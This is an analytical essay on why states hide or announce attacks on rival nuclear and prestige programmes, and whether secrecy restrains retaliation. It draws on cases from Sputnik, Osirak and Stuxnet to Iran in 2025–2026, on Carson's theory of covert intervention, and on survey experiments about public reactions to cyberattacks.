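According to O'Neill's *Nuclear Weapons and National Prestige* (2006), a country has prestige when members of a group generally believe that it has some desirable quality and this belief gives it power among them. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Nuclear Weapons and Clear Lines* distinguishes prestige from quality and reputation. A country has quality if its scientists are good, reputation if other countries think they are, and prestige if other countries think that everyone else thinks so too. Prestige matters to a government choosing between two blocs because it wants to join the one that others are joining.

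Beliefs about other people's beliefs are hard to form unless something public settles the matter. A nuclear test or a moon landing does this because it either happens or it doesn't. Literacy improves by degrees, and no one can name the day a country became literate. (AI has no obvious finishing line either, though a government could declare one.)

In *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*, Musgrave and Nexon quote a November 1962 tape on which President Kennedy complains to NASA officials that the United States had put up two or three times as many satellites as the Soviet Union, yet nobody believed it was ahead. He mentioned an instrument at Stanford that everybody told him was the best in the world, but the others had to remind him that it was a linear accelerator. He said it was wonderful, but "nobody knows anything about it". He wanted everything tied to reaching the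 moon before the Russians.

Musgrave and Nexon describe Apollo as a purchase of symbolic capital, meaning something a group values for what it stands for. Apollo cost about $98 billion in 2008 dollars, more than four times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Two weeks before Kennedy announced Apollo, his defence secretary and the head of NASA advised him that the United States was behind only in "space spectaculars", and recommended missions aimed mainly at prestige.

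The intended audience was largely foreign. In polls the government commissioned in 1961, 78 per cent of Britons thought the Soviet Union led in space and 7 per cent thought the United States did. A government can therefore run a prestige programme to impress allies whose citizens will never demand revenge if it is attacked. Any claim that the government's own citizens take pride in the programme needs separate evidence.

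O'Neill's definition also suggests a reason for attackers to stay silent that has little to do with public anger. After an announced strike, everyone knows about the damage and knows that everyone else knows. After an unexplained explosion, foreign governments may each suspect sabotage without being sure what the others have concluded, so the target loses less prestige and has less to win back. The Institute for Advanced Study essay adds that outside coercion raises the prestige value of defiance, which suggests that boasting about an attack may give the target a stronger reason to continue the programme.

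### Sputnik and the alarm in Washington

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch is a useful test of whether a public becomes alarmed on its own when its country loses standing or learns to be alarmed from politicians, though it was not an attack that Americans could retaliate against.

*American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958) records a meeting at which the social psychologist Donald Michael reviewed opinion polls. Six months before the Sputnik launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. Afterwards, only half of a Gallup sample in Washington and Chicago thought Sputnik had hurt American prestige, and 60 per cent expected the United States to make the next great advance. In another poll, 13 per cent believed the country had fallen dangerously behind, 36 per cent that it was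 behind but would catch up, and 46 per cent that it was at least level. Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where politicians had judged public feeling by the newspapers and then made statements that added to the confusion.

The timing partly supports him. According to a history published by NASA, the furor took several days to build while opinion-makers worked out what the launch meant. An aide recalled that Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, began planning a public inquiry on the night of the launch. Johnson saw an issue that could help his career and his party. Eisenhower said on 9 October that the Soviets had put "one small ball in the air", and critics took this as proof that he was out of touch.

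Other evidence suggests a more anxious public. The same NASA history reports that an informal US Information Agency analysis, made within two weeks of the launch, found that Americans widely accepted Soviet claims of technological superiority. The analysis also described near-hysteria in the United States, which was worrying friendly countries. According to the magazine American Heritage, Gallup soon found that half of Americans believed the Soviets led in missiles. But the magazine also describes how this belief spread from experts to journalists to readers, and Michael's figures suggest that many people believed the Soviets were ahead without demanding anything.

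I think the polls show that politicians and editors overestimated public alarm and then increased it. The polls don't show that the alarm was imaginary, because 49 per cent of people in one of Michael's own polls thought the country was behind. In the toy model of secrecy, the political damage a leader expects from doing nothing (D) depends on what the leader believes about the public, so Eisenhower's critics could raise D by talking as if the public were already furious.

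On 6 December 1957 an American rocket carrying a small satellite exploded on its launch pad in front of reporters, and newspapers called it "Flopnik". The Soviet government hid its failures. When a missile blew up on its pad in October 1960 and killed dozens of people, including the commander of the rocket forces, Moscow announced that he had died in a plane crash. The Soviet moon rocket failed on all four launches between 1969 and 1972, and Moscow did not admit the rocket had existed until 1989. Hiding a failure protected the programme's standing as long as no one else publicised it.

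### Iraq and Syria

Before Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, Iraq's nuclear programme had suffered several attacks. In April 1979 a bomb in France destroyed reactor parts awaiting shipment. In June 1980 someone killed an Egyptian physicist who worked for Iraq. Many people suspected Israel of both, but it claimed neither. Saddam Hussein rewarded his senior scientists with money and luxury cars and did not strike back. Iranian jets damaged the site that September, at the start of the Iran–Iraq War, and Iraq denied that the damage was serious.

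Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor on 7 June 1981. In its *Statement on the Bombing of the Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), the Israeli government said it felt "duty-bound to explain to enlightened public opinion" why it had acted. Opponents of Prime Minister Menachem Begin accused him of bombing for votes in the election three weeks later, which he won narrowly.

Israel publicly claimed its 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor, a prominent project, and Iraq responded with diplomacy. On 19 June, the United Nations Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. The Independent (2021) recounts that Ronald Reagan suspended some arms sales to Israel and worked with Iraq on the condemnation. Iraq was losing aircraft in its war with Iran and could not easily have reached Israel, so its restraint is weak evidence of how angry Iraqis were. Saddam controlled the press, and there is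 no reliable record of what Iraqis wanted.

Iraq's more important response was secret. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who interviewed Iraqi scientists, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid set off a new covert weapons programme, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical route. A USC Dornsife article cites her finding that the earlier effort had been "both directionless and disorganized". In October 1981, Saddam explained to his advisers why he had expected the attack and why he wanted nuclear weapons, according to the Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Senior Advisors* (1981). A hidden weapons programme could not earn prestige in O'Neill's sense, so he must mainly have wanted something else from it.

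On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, later judged very likely to have been a reactor. Israel said nothing, and its military censor stopped Israeli journalists from reporting what they knew. Syria announced that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions. President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the aircraft had hit an unused military building, and his government cleared the site.

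George W. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he had suggested revealing the operation after a while, to isolate Syria. The Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, wanted total secrecy because he did not want to back Syria into a corner and force Assad to retaliate. This is unusually direct evidence that an attacker chose silence to make restraint easier for the other side. But Bush does not report whether Olmert thought the pressure on Assad would come from the public, his generals, other Arab governments or his own pride.

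Assad also had a reason to keep quiet that was unrelated to revenge, because Syria had promised to declare any reactor to international inspectors and had not declared this one. The reactor was never a prestige programme, since Syrians didn't know about it. In April 2008 the United States published photographs of the reactor and said that Israel had destroyed it. Syria still did not retaliate. It did not retaliate either when Israel formally acknowledged the attack in March 2018, seven years into Syria's civil war. If Israel's silence helped prevent retaliation, it probably helped most in the first weeks.

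### Iran, 2010 to 2020

Computer security researchers exposed Stuxnet in the summer of 2010. Iranian officials first said that it had done no serious damage. On 29 November, the day attackers killed one Iranian nuclear scientist and wounded another, President Ahmadinejad conceded that enemies had caused problems for a limited number of centrifuges. In June 2012 *The New York Times* reported that the United States and Israel had created the virus. Neither government acknowledged doing so. By then Iranians had been hearing for two years that the damage was small and the problem solved. Iran launched no military strikes on either country. American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on banks in the United States and on Saudi Arabia's oil company. Those attacks may have been a reply to Stuxnet, to sanctions or to other cyberattacks.

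On 27 November 2020 attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western intelligence agencies regarded as the leader of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. The attack was covert only in that Israel did not claim it. Iran's government blamed Israel almost at once and gave Fakhrizadeh a state funeral. Small crowds of hardliners protested in Tehran. An opinion article in the hardline newspaper *Kayhan* suggested attacking the Israeli port of Haifa.

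On 1 December, within days of the killing, parliament passed a law ordering the government to enrich uranium to 20 per cent, far above the limit in the 2015 nuclear agreement, and to restrict inspections if sanctions relief did not come within two months. President Hassan Rouhani opposed it as harmful to diplomacy. Conservative legislators had been working on the bill before the killing and wanted to constrain him, so the law was not an act of public revenge. A University of Maryland poll early in 2021 found that most Iranians approved of the law, but it was taken after the law had passed.

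Raising enrichment was a convenient reply because it killed nobody, could be expressed as a number everyone understood, and repaired the programme's prestige. Iran used it again in April 2021. A day after Rouhani inaugurated new centrifuges on National Nuclear Technology Day, sabotage cut the power at Natanz. Two days later Iran, which blamed Israel, announced that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent.

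Polls of Iranians suggest that the nuclear programme is popular, with reservations. The University of Maryland's telephone surveys have repeatedly found that large majorities think it important for the country to develop the programme. In a 2024 telephone survey of about 2,300 people, roughly seven in ten favoured having nuclear weapons, which earlier polls had generally not found. But GAMAAN, a research group in the Netherlands, recruits respondents online and tends to find more opponents of the government. After the war of June 2025, more of its respondents blamed the Islamic Republic for the war than blamed Israel. People may be more cautious on the telephone, and an online survey may attract dissidents, so public opinion probably lies somewhere between the two results. Iranians can also be proud of the programme without wanting missiles fired on its behalf, and none of these polls settles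 how many want that.

### June 2025 and a reply made for television

On 22 June 2025, nine days after Israel began its open attacks, American bombers struck Natanz and two other Iranian nuclear sites. Donald Trump announced on television that they had been "completely and totally obliterated". It was a very public humiliation for a prestige programme. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, joined a protest in Tehran that day. A senior legislator said parliament favoured closing the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, but the decision belonged to the country's security council, which left the strait open.

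The next day, Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid, an American base in Qatar, after warning of the attack. It said it had chosen the number to match the bombs the Americans had dropped. The attack killed nobody. State television announced it with martial music and called it mighty and successful. Trump thanked Iran for the early notice and declared a ceasefire within hours.

Iran had done something similar in January 2020, after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani and publicly acknowledged it. Iran warned Iraq before firing missiles at a base there that housed American troops. More than 100 of them suffered brain injuries but none died, though Iranian state television claimed that 80 had been killed. Iranians who believed the report would think their government had taken severe revenge, while the US government knew its actual casualties and could decide not to strike back.

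| Event | What the target's public knew | What it demanded | Who voiced the demand | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 (no attack) | The Soviet Union was first into orbit | Little, by most polls | Senators, editors, officers | Played it down, then sped up a satellite launch |
| Osirak, 1981 | Israel had bombed the reactor | No reliable record | Iraq's government | Went to the UN and began a secret weapons programme |
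| Syrian reactor, 2007 | Israeli aircraft had attacked something | No reliable record | Nobody prominent | Complained, cleared the site |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | Malware had caused some trouble; press named culprits in 2012 | No clear demand for force | Officials promised to resist | Minimised the damage; hackers may have replied |
| Fakhrizadeh, 2020 | Who had died, and that Iran blamed Israel | Revenge, at small protests | Hardline legislators and a newspaper | Raised enrichment, cut inspections |
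| American strikes, June 2025 | Almost everything except the extent of the damage | Revenge, at rallies the state encouraged | Political leaders, commanders, legislators | Fired missiles with warning, ended cooperation with inspectors |

The records for Iraq, Syria and Iran are poor because their governments decided which demands people could safely make. Even so, the three most visible attacks did not lead to the most forceful replies the governments could have made. The June 2025 attack is serious evidence against the strong form of the claim about publics, which holds that leaders have to escalate once their people know who attacked, so only secrecy can prevent escalation. The attacker boasted about the attack and the target was a source of national pride, yet Iran's leaders chose a reply that was unlikely to kill anyone.

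They could do so because retaliation can be limited. The leader in the toy model gains 6 from retaliating, faces political damage of 8 if he does nothing and risks 10 in escalation. If his whole public blames the attacker, doing nothing leaves him 8 worse off and full retaliation leaves him 4 worse off, so he retaliates if those are his only options. Suppose he can also fire missiles after a warning, which gains him 2, risks only 3 and removes 6 of the 8 points of political damage. This leaves him 3 worse off, so it is his best choice. If his public had never learned who attacked, he would have done nothing. In this invented example, secrecy saves the attacker from a staged missile attack but not from a war, because the leader wouldn't have chosen full retaliation even if his public had known.

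A weaker form of the claim still holds, since the Iranian leadership evidently thought it had to be seen to do something. Iran was also in poor condition for a larger fight in June 2025, because nine days of Israeli bombing had badly damaged its air defences. A stronger country might have done more than make a gesture. Staged retaliation is also dangerous. Hours after firing its missiles in January 2020, Iran mistook a Ukrainian airliner for an attack and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. It denied this for three days, and when it admitted it, Iranians protested against their own government.

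### Hiding the damage

The more a leader has praised a programme, the worse he looks if he ignores an attack on it, but the more he would like people to think that the attack did little. On 26 June 2025 Khamenei said that Trump had exaggerated the effect of the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites and that they had achieved nothing significant. A day earlier, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman had called the sites badly damaged. Playing down the damage weakens the case for retaliation. This is easier when nobody has claimed the attack, but Khamenei did it after one of the most heavily publicised air raids in years.

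The wish to hide damage can also affect inspections. Iran's parliament voted on 25 June 2025 to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency. JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026) reports that by November 2026 Iran had given the agency neither information about its declared nuclear material nor access to it. Iran said that inspections could not resume until the United States lifted its military threat. Security concerns are enough to explain the refusal, since an enemy could use an inspector's report to choose its next targets. Iran's nuclear chief also gave security as the reason for building underground, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). But keeping inspectors out has also spared the government an independent account of its losses.

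The limited reply of 2025 did not bring lasting peace. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the Americans kept up a naval blockade after a ceasefire in April. Since early September, American forces have carried out small strikes without announcing them, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026), which relays reporting by Air & Space Forces Magazine. Trump confirmed some of them in early November, as the Associated Press reported in *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026).

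Later that month Iran attacked American military targets in Bahrain three times in five days. An analyst in Tehran told reporters this could mark a shift, because for months Iran had waited to be attacked before retaliating. WXXI News' *Iran launches a third round of strikes on Bahrain* (2026) also quotes Hamidreza Azizi of the International Crisis Group, who thought Iran's leaders were weighing whether breaking the blockade by force would be less damaging than living with it. They could make that calculation, which is about oil revenue, whether or not anyone in Washington announced the air strikes.

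## Carson's theory of 2018 and the rival explanations for covert force

Carson argues in *Secret Wars* that secrecy restrains retaliation in two ways. It keeps publics uninformed, and it shows the target's leaders that the attacker wants to keep the fight small. The second could restrain those leaders even if every voter knew the truth. Other scholars explain covert attacks by military surprise, low cost, international law or the attacker's own reluctant voters. If any of these explains the restraint that follows a covert attack, that restraint is not evidence that keeping publics uninformed caused it.

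### Limited war after 1918

Carson studies outside powers that secretly join a local war, as several did in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. He asks why they hide their part, and why rival powers that find out often keep the secret. The rivals' silence is harder to explain, since a government that catches its enemy in a secret war could expose and embarrass it.

Carson's theory starts with the First World War. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and a week later Germany, Russia, France and Britain were fighting too. In *Austin Carson* (2019), an interview with E-International Relations, he argues that leaders saw how easily a regional war could grow, and how miscalculation and hawkish pressure at home contributed. Preble's review in War on the Rocks (2019) quotes Carson's view that war had become "unacceptably costly" while leaders' ability to control escalation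 had weakened. Aircraft and submarines offered some help because, as Winter-Levy notes, they made it easier for a state to use force anonymously.

The Spanish Civil War, which began in 1936, is Carson's earliest full case. Hitler sent aircraft and airmen to support General Franco's rebellion, and the first airmen travelled in civilian clothes, posing as tourists. Italy sent tens of thousands of men and called them volunteers, while the Soviet Union sent tanks and pilots to the Spanish government. All three countries had signed an agreement not to intervene. Winter-Levy describes German records, found by Carson, that show officials tracking the Soviet operation and adjusting their own to avoid encouraging hawks in France and Britain.

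Carson explains such behaviour by borrowing from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who compared social life to a theatre. The public sees what happens on stage, but rival governments can also see backstage. They tacitly cooperate to put on a limited war, hiding whatever would spoil the performance. Carson expects a state to hide its involvement when the danger of escalation is severe, for instance when the forces of two great powers may clash or when the fighting would spread to another country. He expects a rival to keep the secret as long as nobody else is exposing it.

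### The domestic half and the signalling half

In the domestic half of Carson's theory, secrecy prevents public pressure in both countries. The signalling half depends on what the attacker gives up to keep its role secret. Abram Shulsky, reviewing Carson in the *Naval War College Review* in 2019, lists a smaller force, a narrower choice of weapons, clumsier logistics, and no credit for standing by an ally. A government that accepts these handicaps shows that it wants to win, but only within limits. The other side shows the same thing when it detects the intervention and says nothing.

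The toy model shows how hard it is to tell the two halves apart. A leader who gains 6 from retaliating (B), faces political damage of 8 for doing nothing (D) and risks 10 in escalation (C) will retaliate if his whole public blames the attacker, because 6 + 8 is more than 10. Secrecy could restrain him by cutting the chance of public blame to 0.3, which lowers the total to 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 8.4. It could also persuade him that the attacker will go no further, so that he has less to deter and B falls to 1. He then holds back even though his whole public knows, because 1 + 8 is less than 10. If a newspaper exposes the attacker, who still admits nothing, the leader retaliates in the first case but still holds back in the second.

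Evidence for Carson's theory does not necessarily show that secrecy works by keeping publics out, because the theory also relies on signalling. In the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Carson calls domestic politics "only half the story" and writes that signalling can work whatever the mood in either country. Schuessler reports in the same roundtable that the theory correctly accounts for what states did and why in 12 of the 16 interventions in the book, but that count does not separate domestic politics from signalling.

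Carson explains "open secrets", interventions that are only nominally covert, mostly through the signalling half of his theory. In the 1980s, for example, the press exposed American aid to the Afghan rebels while officials kept denying it. Carson thinks wide coverage reduces the benefit of secrecy without eliminating it, because a government that will not admit the obvious still shows that it cares about keeping the conflict limited.

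### Surprise, cost, law and reluctant voters

The oldest reason to hide an attack is to catch the enemy unprepared. Carson's example is China's entry into the Korean War. More than 200,000 Chinese soldiers crossed into North Korea in the autumn of 1950, marching by night and hiding by day, and their main offensive in late November stunned the American command. Beijing still called them volunteers, but it did not try to hide an army of that size once it had attacked. Reiter points out that it could not have. China wanted to drive American forces off the peninsula, and a small, deniable force could not do that.

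Secrecy meant to achieve surprise should therefore end once the attack happens, as it did when Israel announced that it had bombed Osirak. It may last longer if the attacker wants to use the same method again. *Conceal or Reveal?* examines this trade-off in peacetime, when revealing a secret capability can benefit a state politically but may make the capability less effective in war. Public opinion does not matter in either case.

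Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist, argues in *Covert Regime Change* (2018) that leaders chose covert action because they thought secrecy reduced the chance of success moderately and the costs greatly. They acted openly when success, or a display of resolve, mattered enough to justify the higher costs. Her dataset, which Preble reviewed, contains 64 covert and six overt American attempts to replace foreign governments. Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), who review the book in *Roundtable 13-3*, report that 39 per cent of the covert attempts replaced the government, against 66 per cent of the overt ones. The overt figure represents only four successes, and Washington chose different targets for open and secret operations, so the gap is a poor measure of how much secrecy reduces the chance of success.

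In a hypothetical case where replacing a government is worth 100, an invasion costs 80 and a covert operation costs 10, success rates of 66 percent for the invasion and 39 percent for the covert operation mean that the invasion loses 14 on average and the covert operation gains 29. But lower cost cannot explain everything in the data. Grauer notes that the first eighteen operations against governments in the rival camp all failed, with no success until Afghanistan at the end of the Cold War. An operation that almost never works loses on average even at a cost of 10. Rovner suggests that leaders try operations that are unlikely to succeed when they can deny responsibility for a disaster. That would make public opinion part of the explanation again, this time opinion in the attacking country.

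In O'Rourke's data, governments that survived an American attempt to overthrow them were considerably more likely to have a militarised dispute with the United States over the next ten years than governments that Washington had left alone. The targeted governments may have been more hostile to begin with. Still, the finding weakens the case for treating an absence of immediate reprisals as proof that a covert attack went unpunished.

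Another explanation is based on international law. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with exceptions such as self-defence. Poznansky, in *In the Shadow of International Law*, argues that leaders who want to overthrow a foreign government act openly if they can find a legal exemption and covertly if they can't. According to a review in *CLLR Issue 46.1*, secrecy lets them keep their credibility and avoid the consequences of hypocrisy.

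Poznansky's evidence includes the Dominican Republic, where Lyndon Johnson sent troops openly in April 1965. The administration first said the troops were protecting American citizens. In early May the Organization of American States created a peacekeeping force, which gave them a reason to stay and influence the political outcome. Four years earlier, Kennedy had no comparable excuse for invading Cuba, and he used exiles. The comparison supports Poznansky, but the OAS created its force after the American troops had landed, so Johnson was partly seeking legal grounds for something he had already done.

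Iraq is a harder case for Poznansky's theory. Responsible Statecraft (2021) argues that, by his reasoning, the Bush administration would have tried to overthrow Saddam Hussein covertly in 2003, because it had no authorisation from the Security Council. Instead, it invaded openly. American officials did claim that older resolutions authorised the war, but if a claim that weak counts as an exemption, a determined government can nearly always find one.

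The last explanation is that leaders in democracies hide force from voters who would object to it. Franklin Roosevelt is an example. In August 1941 the House of Representatives extended military conscription by a single vote. The next month a German submarine fired on the American destroyer *Greer*. Roosevelt told the country that the submarine had fired first and without warning. He left out that the *Greer* had been following the submarine for hours and reporting its position to a British aircraft, which dropped depth charges. He then announced that American warships would shoot at Axis vessels in waters vital to American defence. Schuessler, who has written on this episode, sees presidents as deceiving the public to drag it towards war, the reverse of what Carson describes.

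Downes and Lilley often appear in discussions of this explanation, but Weeks lists them, with O'Rourke, among scholars who depart from it. Experiments by Carnegie and colleagues and by Myrick also lend it little support, since the American participants cared more about results than about secrecy. The explanation fits the evasion of Congress in the Iran–Contra affair better than it fits fear of voters.

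### Messages between governments

In *Covert Communication*, Carson and Yarhi-Milo extend the signalling idea by arguing that governments can send each other credible messages through covert action. They mention Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as an attempt to coerce an adversary, but their main cases are American and Soviet interventions in Angola and Afghanistan.

In her review of the article (*Article Review 76*), O'Rourke (2017) describes three ways covert action could show a government's resolve. It spends money the government cannot recover, risks provoking the other side, and exposes the leader to trouble at home if the operation becomes public, a risk that a less determined leader would avoid. O'Rourke finds each plausible, but notes that open intervention costs more, risks more and exposes a leader to more trouble, so choosing covert action might equally show a lack of resolve.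 She writes that American officials knew an invasion was more likely to succeed in Guatemala and Chile but thought the stakes too low to justify one.

O'Rourke's objection matters for retaliation because Carson's theory requires the target's leaders to see the attacker as both determined and restrained. If they see a weak attacker instead, they may conclude that hitting back is safe. She also asks how they can know that an operation is a signal, given how many other reasons a government has to hide one.

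### What Carson's reviewers dispute

Shulsky's main objection is that the public a leader fears may be dovish. A government that detects an enemy's secret intervention might keep quiet so that it can keep fighting, because the news would frighten its own people or its allies into opposing the war. He adds that a government looks weak if it complains about an attack and does little about it, so silence can protect its reputation abroad even if nobody at home is demanding a response. An observer would see the same silence whether officials feared a hawkish public, a dovish one, or looking weak abroad. Only private records of what officials feared can distinguish these motives, so Nitze's explanation of American secrecy over Korea is better evidence than the secrecy itself.

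In the H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Weeks questions Carson's assumption that people tend to favour firmness and retaliation once a major power has serious interests in a war. The only large covert intervention by a democracy in his book that had no open component was the American one in Afghanistan, which began when Americans were tired of war and unlikely to push their president into one. Weeks also suspects that dictators take bigger risks and find secrets easier to keep, which would make secrecy and danger appear together even if neither caused the other. Carson replies that democratic leaders, single-party rulers and personal dictators all used covert intervention.

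Schuessler doubts that fear of escalation can explain so much. If every major power thinks a large war would be ruinous, he asks, why would hawks who risk one have so much influence? He argues instead that the major powers could accept losing these wars. He would not expect the same discretion between the United States and China over Taiwan, where the stakes are high. Carson answers that leaders fear escalation that nobody intends, when each side responds to the other until neither can stop.

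Arbitter (2020), in his *Book Review* for Small Wars Journal, complains that Carson's narrow criteria leave little room to rebut him. Carson does limit the theory's scope. He told E-International Relations that peacetime covert action and isolated raids where no other major power is involved often have other motives. The theory therefore does not cover an explosion at an enrichment plant or the killing of a scientist, though it is the one people most often cite to explain such attacks. Carson also concedes that rivals who keep each other's secrets may encourage more interventions.

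### What should happen when the secret gets out

The explanations differ most in what they lead one to expect after exposure.

| Explanation | Whom the attacker hides from | When the target's government finds out | When the public finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkish publics | Hawks in both countries | It keeps the secret if it wants to avoid escalation | Demands for force rise, and leaders become more likely to retaliate |
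| Signal of limited aims | Nobody in particular; the target's leaders are meant to notice | It recognises restraint and holds back | Little changes while the attacker still admits nothing |
| Surprise | The target's armed forces | The attack may fail if they learn beforehand; afterwards secrecy has done its work | No effect on retaliation |
| Low cost and reputation | Other governments, and anyone who would hold the attacker to account | The operation continues if the attacker can still deny it | The attacker's reputation suffers; no clear prediction about retaliation |
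| Law against intervention | Governments that would condemn a violation | Little changes unless it publishes proof | The attacker denies it or claims an exemption; no clear prediction about retaliation |
| Dovish voters | The attacker's own voters and legislature | Little changes unless it tells them | Opposition grows in the attacker's country, and the operation may stop |
| Signal of resolve | Publics, while the target's leaders are meant to notice | It backs down, or replies in secret | The contest may become harder to keep limited |

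Most of the rival theories explain why a state would hide an attack but explain little about whether the victim retaliates, so they compete with Carson's theory mainly over the attacker's motives. The domestic half of his theory has two serious competitors as an explanation for the target's restraint. One is that secrecy signals limited aims, and the other is that the target is too weak to retaliate or has too little at stake.

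### The Indian raids of September 2016

On 18 September 2016 gunmen killed 19 soldiers in an attack on an Indian army base at Uri, in Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim. India blamed a militant group based in Pakistan, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi promised that the attackers would not go unpunished. On 29 September Lieutenant General Ranbir Singh, who directed India's military operations, announced that Indian troops had struck militants overnight along the Line of Control, which divides Kashmir. He said the operation was over and that he had telephoned his Pakistani counterpart to tell him so.

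India acknowledged this attack, but Pakistan denied it. Pakistan's army said that there had been no raid, only firing across the line that killed two of its soldiers, and that it would respond forcefully if India ever did strike on Pakistani soil. Two days later it took journalists to the area to support its denial. Several Indian opposition politicians asked their government for proof of the raid, which annoyed Modi's party.

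The attacker had disclosed the raid, but Pakistan's denial created doubt about it and so let its leaders avoid retaliating, as an attacker's secrecy is supposed to do. The army had promised to answer a raid, so it would have faced an audience cost if it admitted one and did nothing. Denying the raid let it avoid a war without breaking that promise. The domestic half of Carson's theory explains this well if the army expected its own public or officers to demand revenge.

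Shulsky's point about weakness explains Pakistan's denial about equally well. Pakistan's army presents itself as the nation's guardian, and an enemy patrol that came and went would have embarrassed it whether or not anyone wanted revenge. The denial may also have been partly accurate. Villagers on the Pakistani side told journalists of short ground attacks close to the line, less dramatic than Indian television suggested, and a smaller raid would have left Pakistan less to avenge.

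India's announcement is easier to explain, but four explanations fit it, so the case is little help in choosing between them. Modi had a hawkish public to satisfy and no doves influential enough to make secrecy worthwhile. O'Rourke would expect openness from a government that wanted to display resolve. Poznansky would point out that Singh claimed self-defence by describing the militants as about to cross and attack Indian cities. The army also kept its plans secret until the troops were back, which fits the need for surprise.

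India's announced raid casts doubt on whether a signal of limited aims needs secrecy. Singh sent such a signal at a press conference by saying that India planned no further operations. India's foreign secretary, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, reportedly told a parliamentary committee that October that the army had carried out limited raids across the line before and that only the publicity was new. If so, Pakistan's restraint after the announced raid looks much like its restraint after the unannounced ones. That restraint was only partial, as the two armies exchanged heavier fire along the line that autumn and killed dozens of people, including civilians.

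In February 2019 Indian aircraft bombed a site at Balakot, well inside Pakistan, after a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police. This time Pakistan's military spokesman announced the intrusion before India did, though he said the bombs had hit nothing. The next day Pakistan sent aircraft across the Line of Control and shot down an Indian fighter, then returned its pilot. Pakistani leaders may have thought they could not deny that jets had flown over their own province, or they may have wanted to respond this time. Either way, they could choose whether to tell their public about the attack, much as Khrushchev could in 1960.

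### Which cases separate the theories

Korea, Cambodia and Spain each fit too many explanations to test any of them. American officials had several reasons for their silence over Korea and Cambodia. In Spain, Reiter notes, the outside powers did not care greatly who won, so they could accept the small forces that secrecy required. Carson, who made his case about Korea in an earlier article, *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015), does not claim that limiting war explains all wartime secrecy, and he accepts that other motives can operate in the same conflict.

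China's offensive in Korea separates the surprise explanation from the others, because Beijing stopped hiding its army once surprise was no longer possible. The open US invasion of Iraq in 2003 counts against the legal explanation, unless one accepts the Bush administration's reading of earlier UN resolutions.

Separating the domestic and signalling halves of Carson's theory requires a rarer kind of case, in which the target's public learns the truth, its leaders learn nothing new and the attacker still admits nothing. The Soviet war in Afghanistan comes close. The CIA at first tried to disguise its role by supplying the rebels with Soviet-designed weapons bought in countries such as Egypt and China, but Soviet newspapers accused the United States of arming them anyway. From 1986 the rebels were shooting down Soviet aircraft with Stingers, which were recognisably American missiles. Soviet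 and Afghan government forces sometimes bombed Pakistani territory near the border, but Moscow did not invade Pakistan or attack American forces. If the domestic half were right, exposure should have increased pressure on Soviet leaders to retaliate in these ways, and there is little sign that it did. Soviet restraint is consistent with the signalling half, but also with the explanation that the Soviet army was already overstretched.

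Syria also showed restraint after Washington publicised the reactor raid in 2008, and Americans stayed calm in 2007 when their government accused Iran of helping to kill their soldiers in Iraq. Censorship may explain why the Soviet and Syrian publics were quiet, but it cannot explain the American reaction. None of these publics had just suffered a sudden attack at home, and a public that had might want force much more.

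## Do people want revenge for a cyberattack? Experiments since 2019

Political scientists cannot stage attacks on a country to study how the public reacts, so they describe imaginary attacks to people and ask what the government should do. Much of this work concerns cyberattacks.

In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story, and a computer randomly assigns one to each participant. On average, the groups then have the same mix of ages, news habits and attitudes toward using force. If their answers differ by more than chance would easily explain, the difference between the stories probably caused it. With 180 people in each of two groups, a gap of 5 percentage points could easily be chance, while a gap of 13 probably isn't.

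The experiments on cyberattacks test two ideas. One is that people react to the damage, so hackers who wreck a power station provoke as much anger as bombers who do. The other is that people react to the means, so bombing the station provokes more anger than hacking it for the same damage. If the means matter, an attacker could reduce the pressure on the target's leaders to retaliate by using computers, even if everyone knew who was responsible.

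### The same deaths by different weapons

In a 2019 study, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider compared attacks that did the same damage by different means. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk, to read about an attack on critical American infrastructure. It was a cyberattack, an airstrike or a nuclear strike, and the severity of its consequences also varied.

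When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per cent of respondents were willing to retaliate with airstrikes if it was a cyberattack, 55 per cent if it was conventional and 62 per cent if it was nuclear. The number of dead did not explain the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks, so the gap came from either the means of attack or something respondents associated with it.

Kreps and Schneider suggest several reasons why people respond less strongly to cyberattacks. People may be unable to imagine a cyberattack on the scale of 11 September 2001. Deaths from a failed water supply would come days later, and there would be no bombs to see. A hacker is also harder to identify than an air force, and readers may have assumed that the culprit was uncertain even if the story never mentioned it. If so, part of the gap reflects doubt about who did it, which is what an attacker's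 secrecy tries to create. Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, also find the reason for the weaker response unclear.

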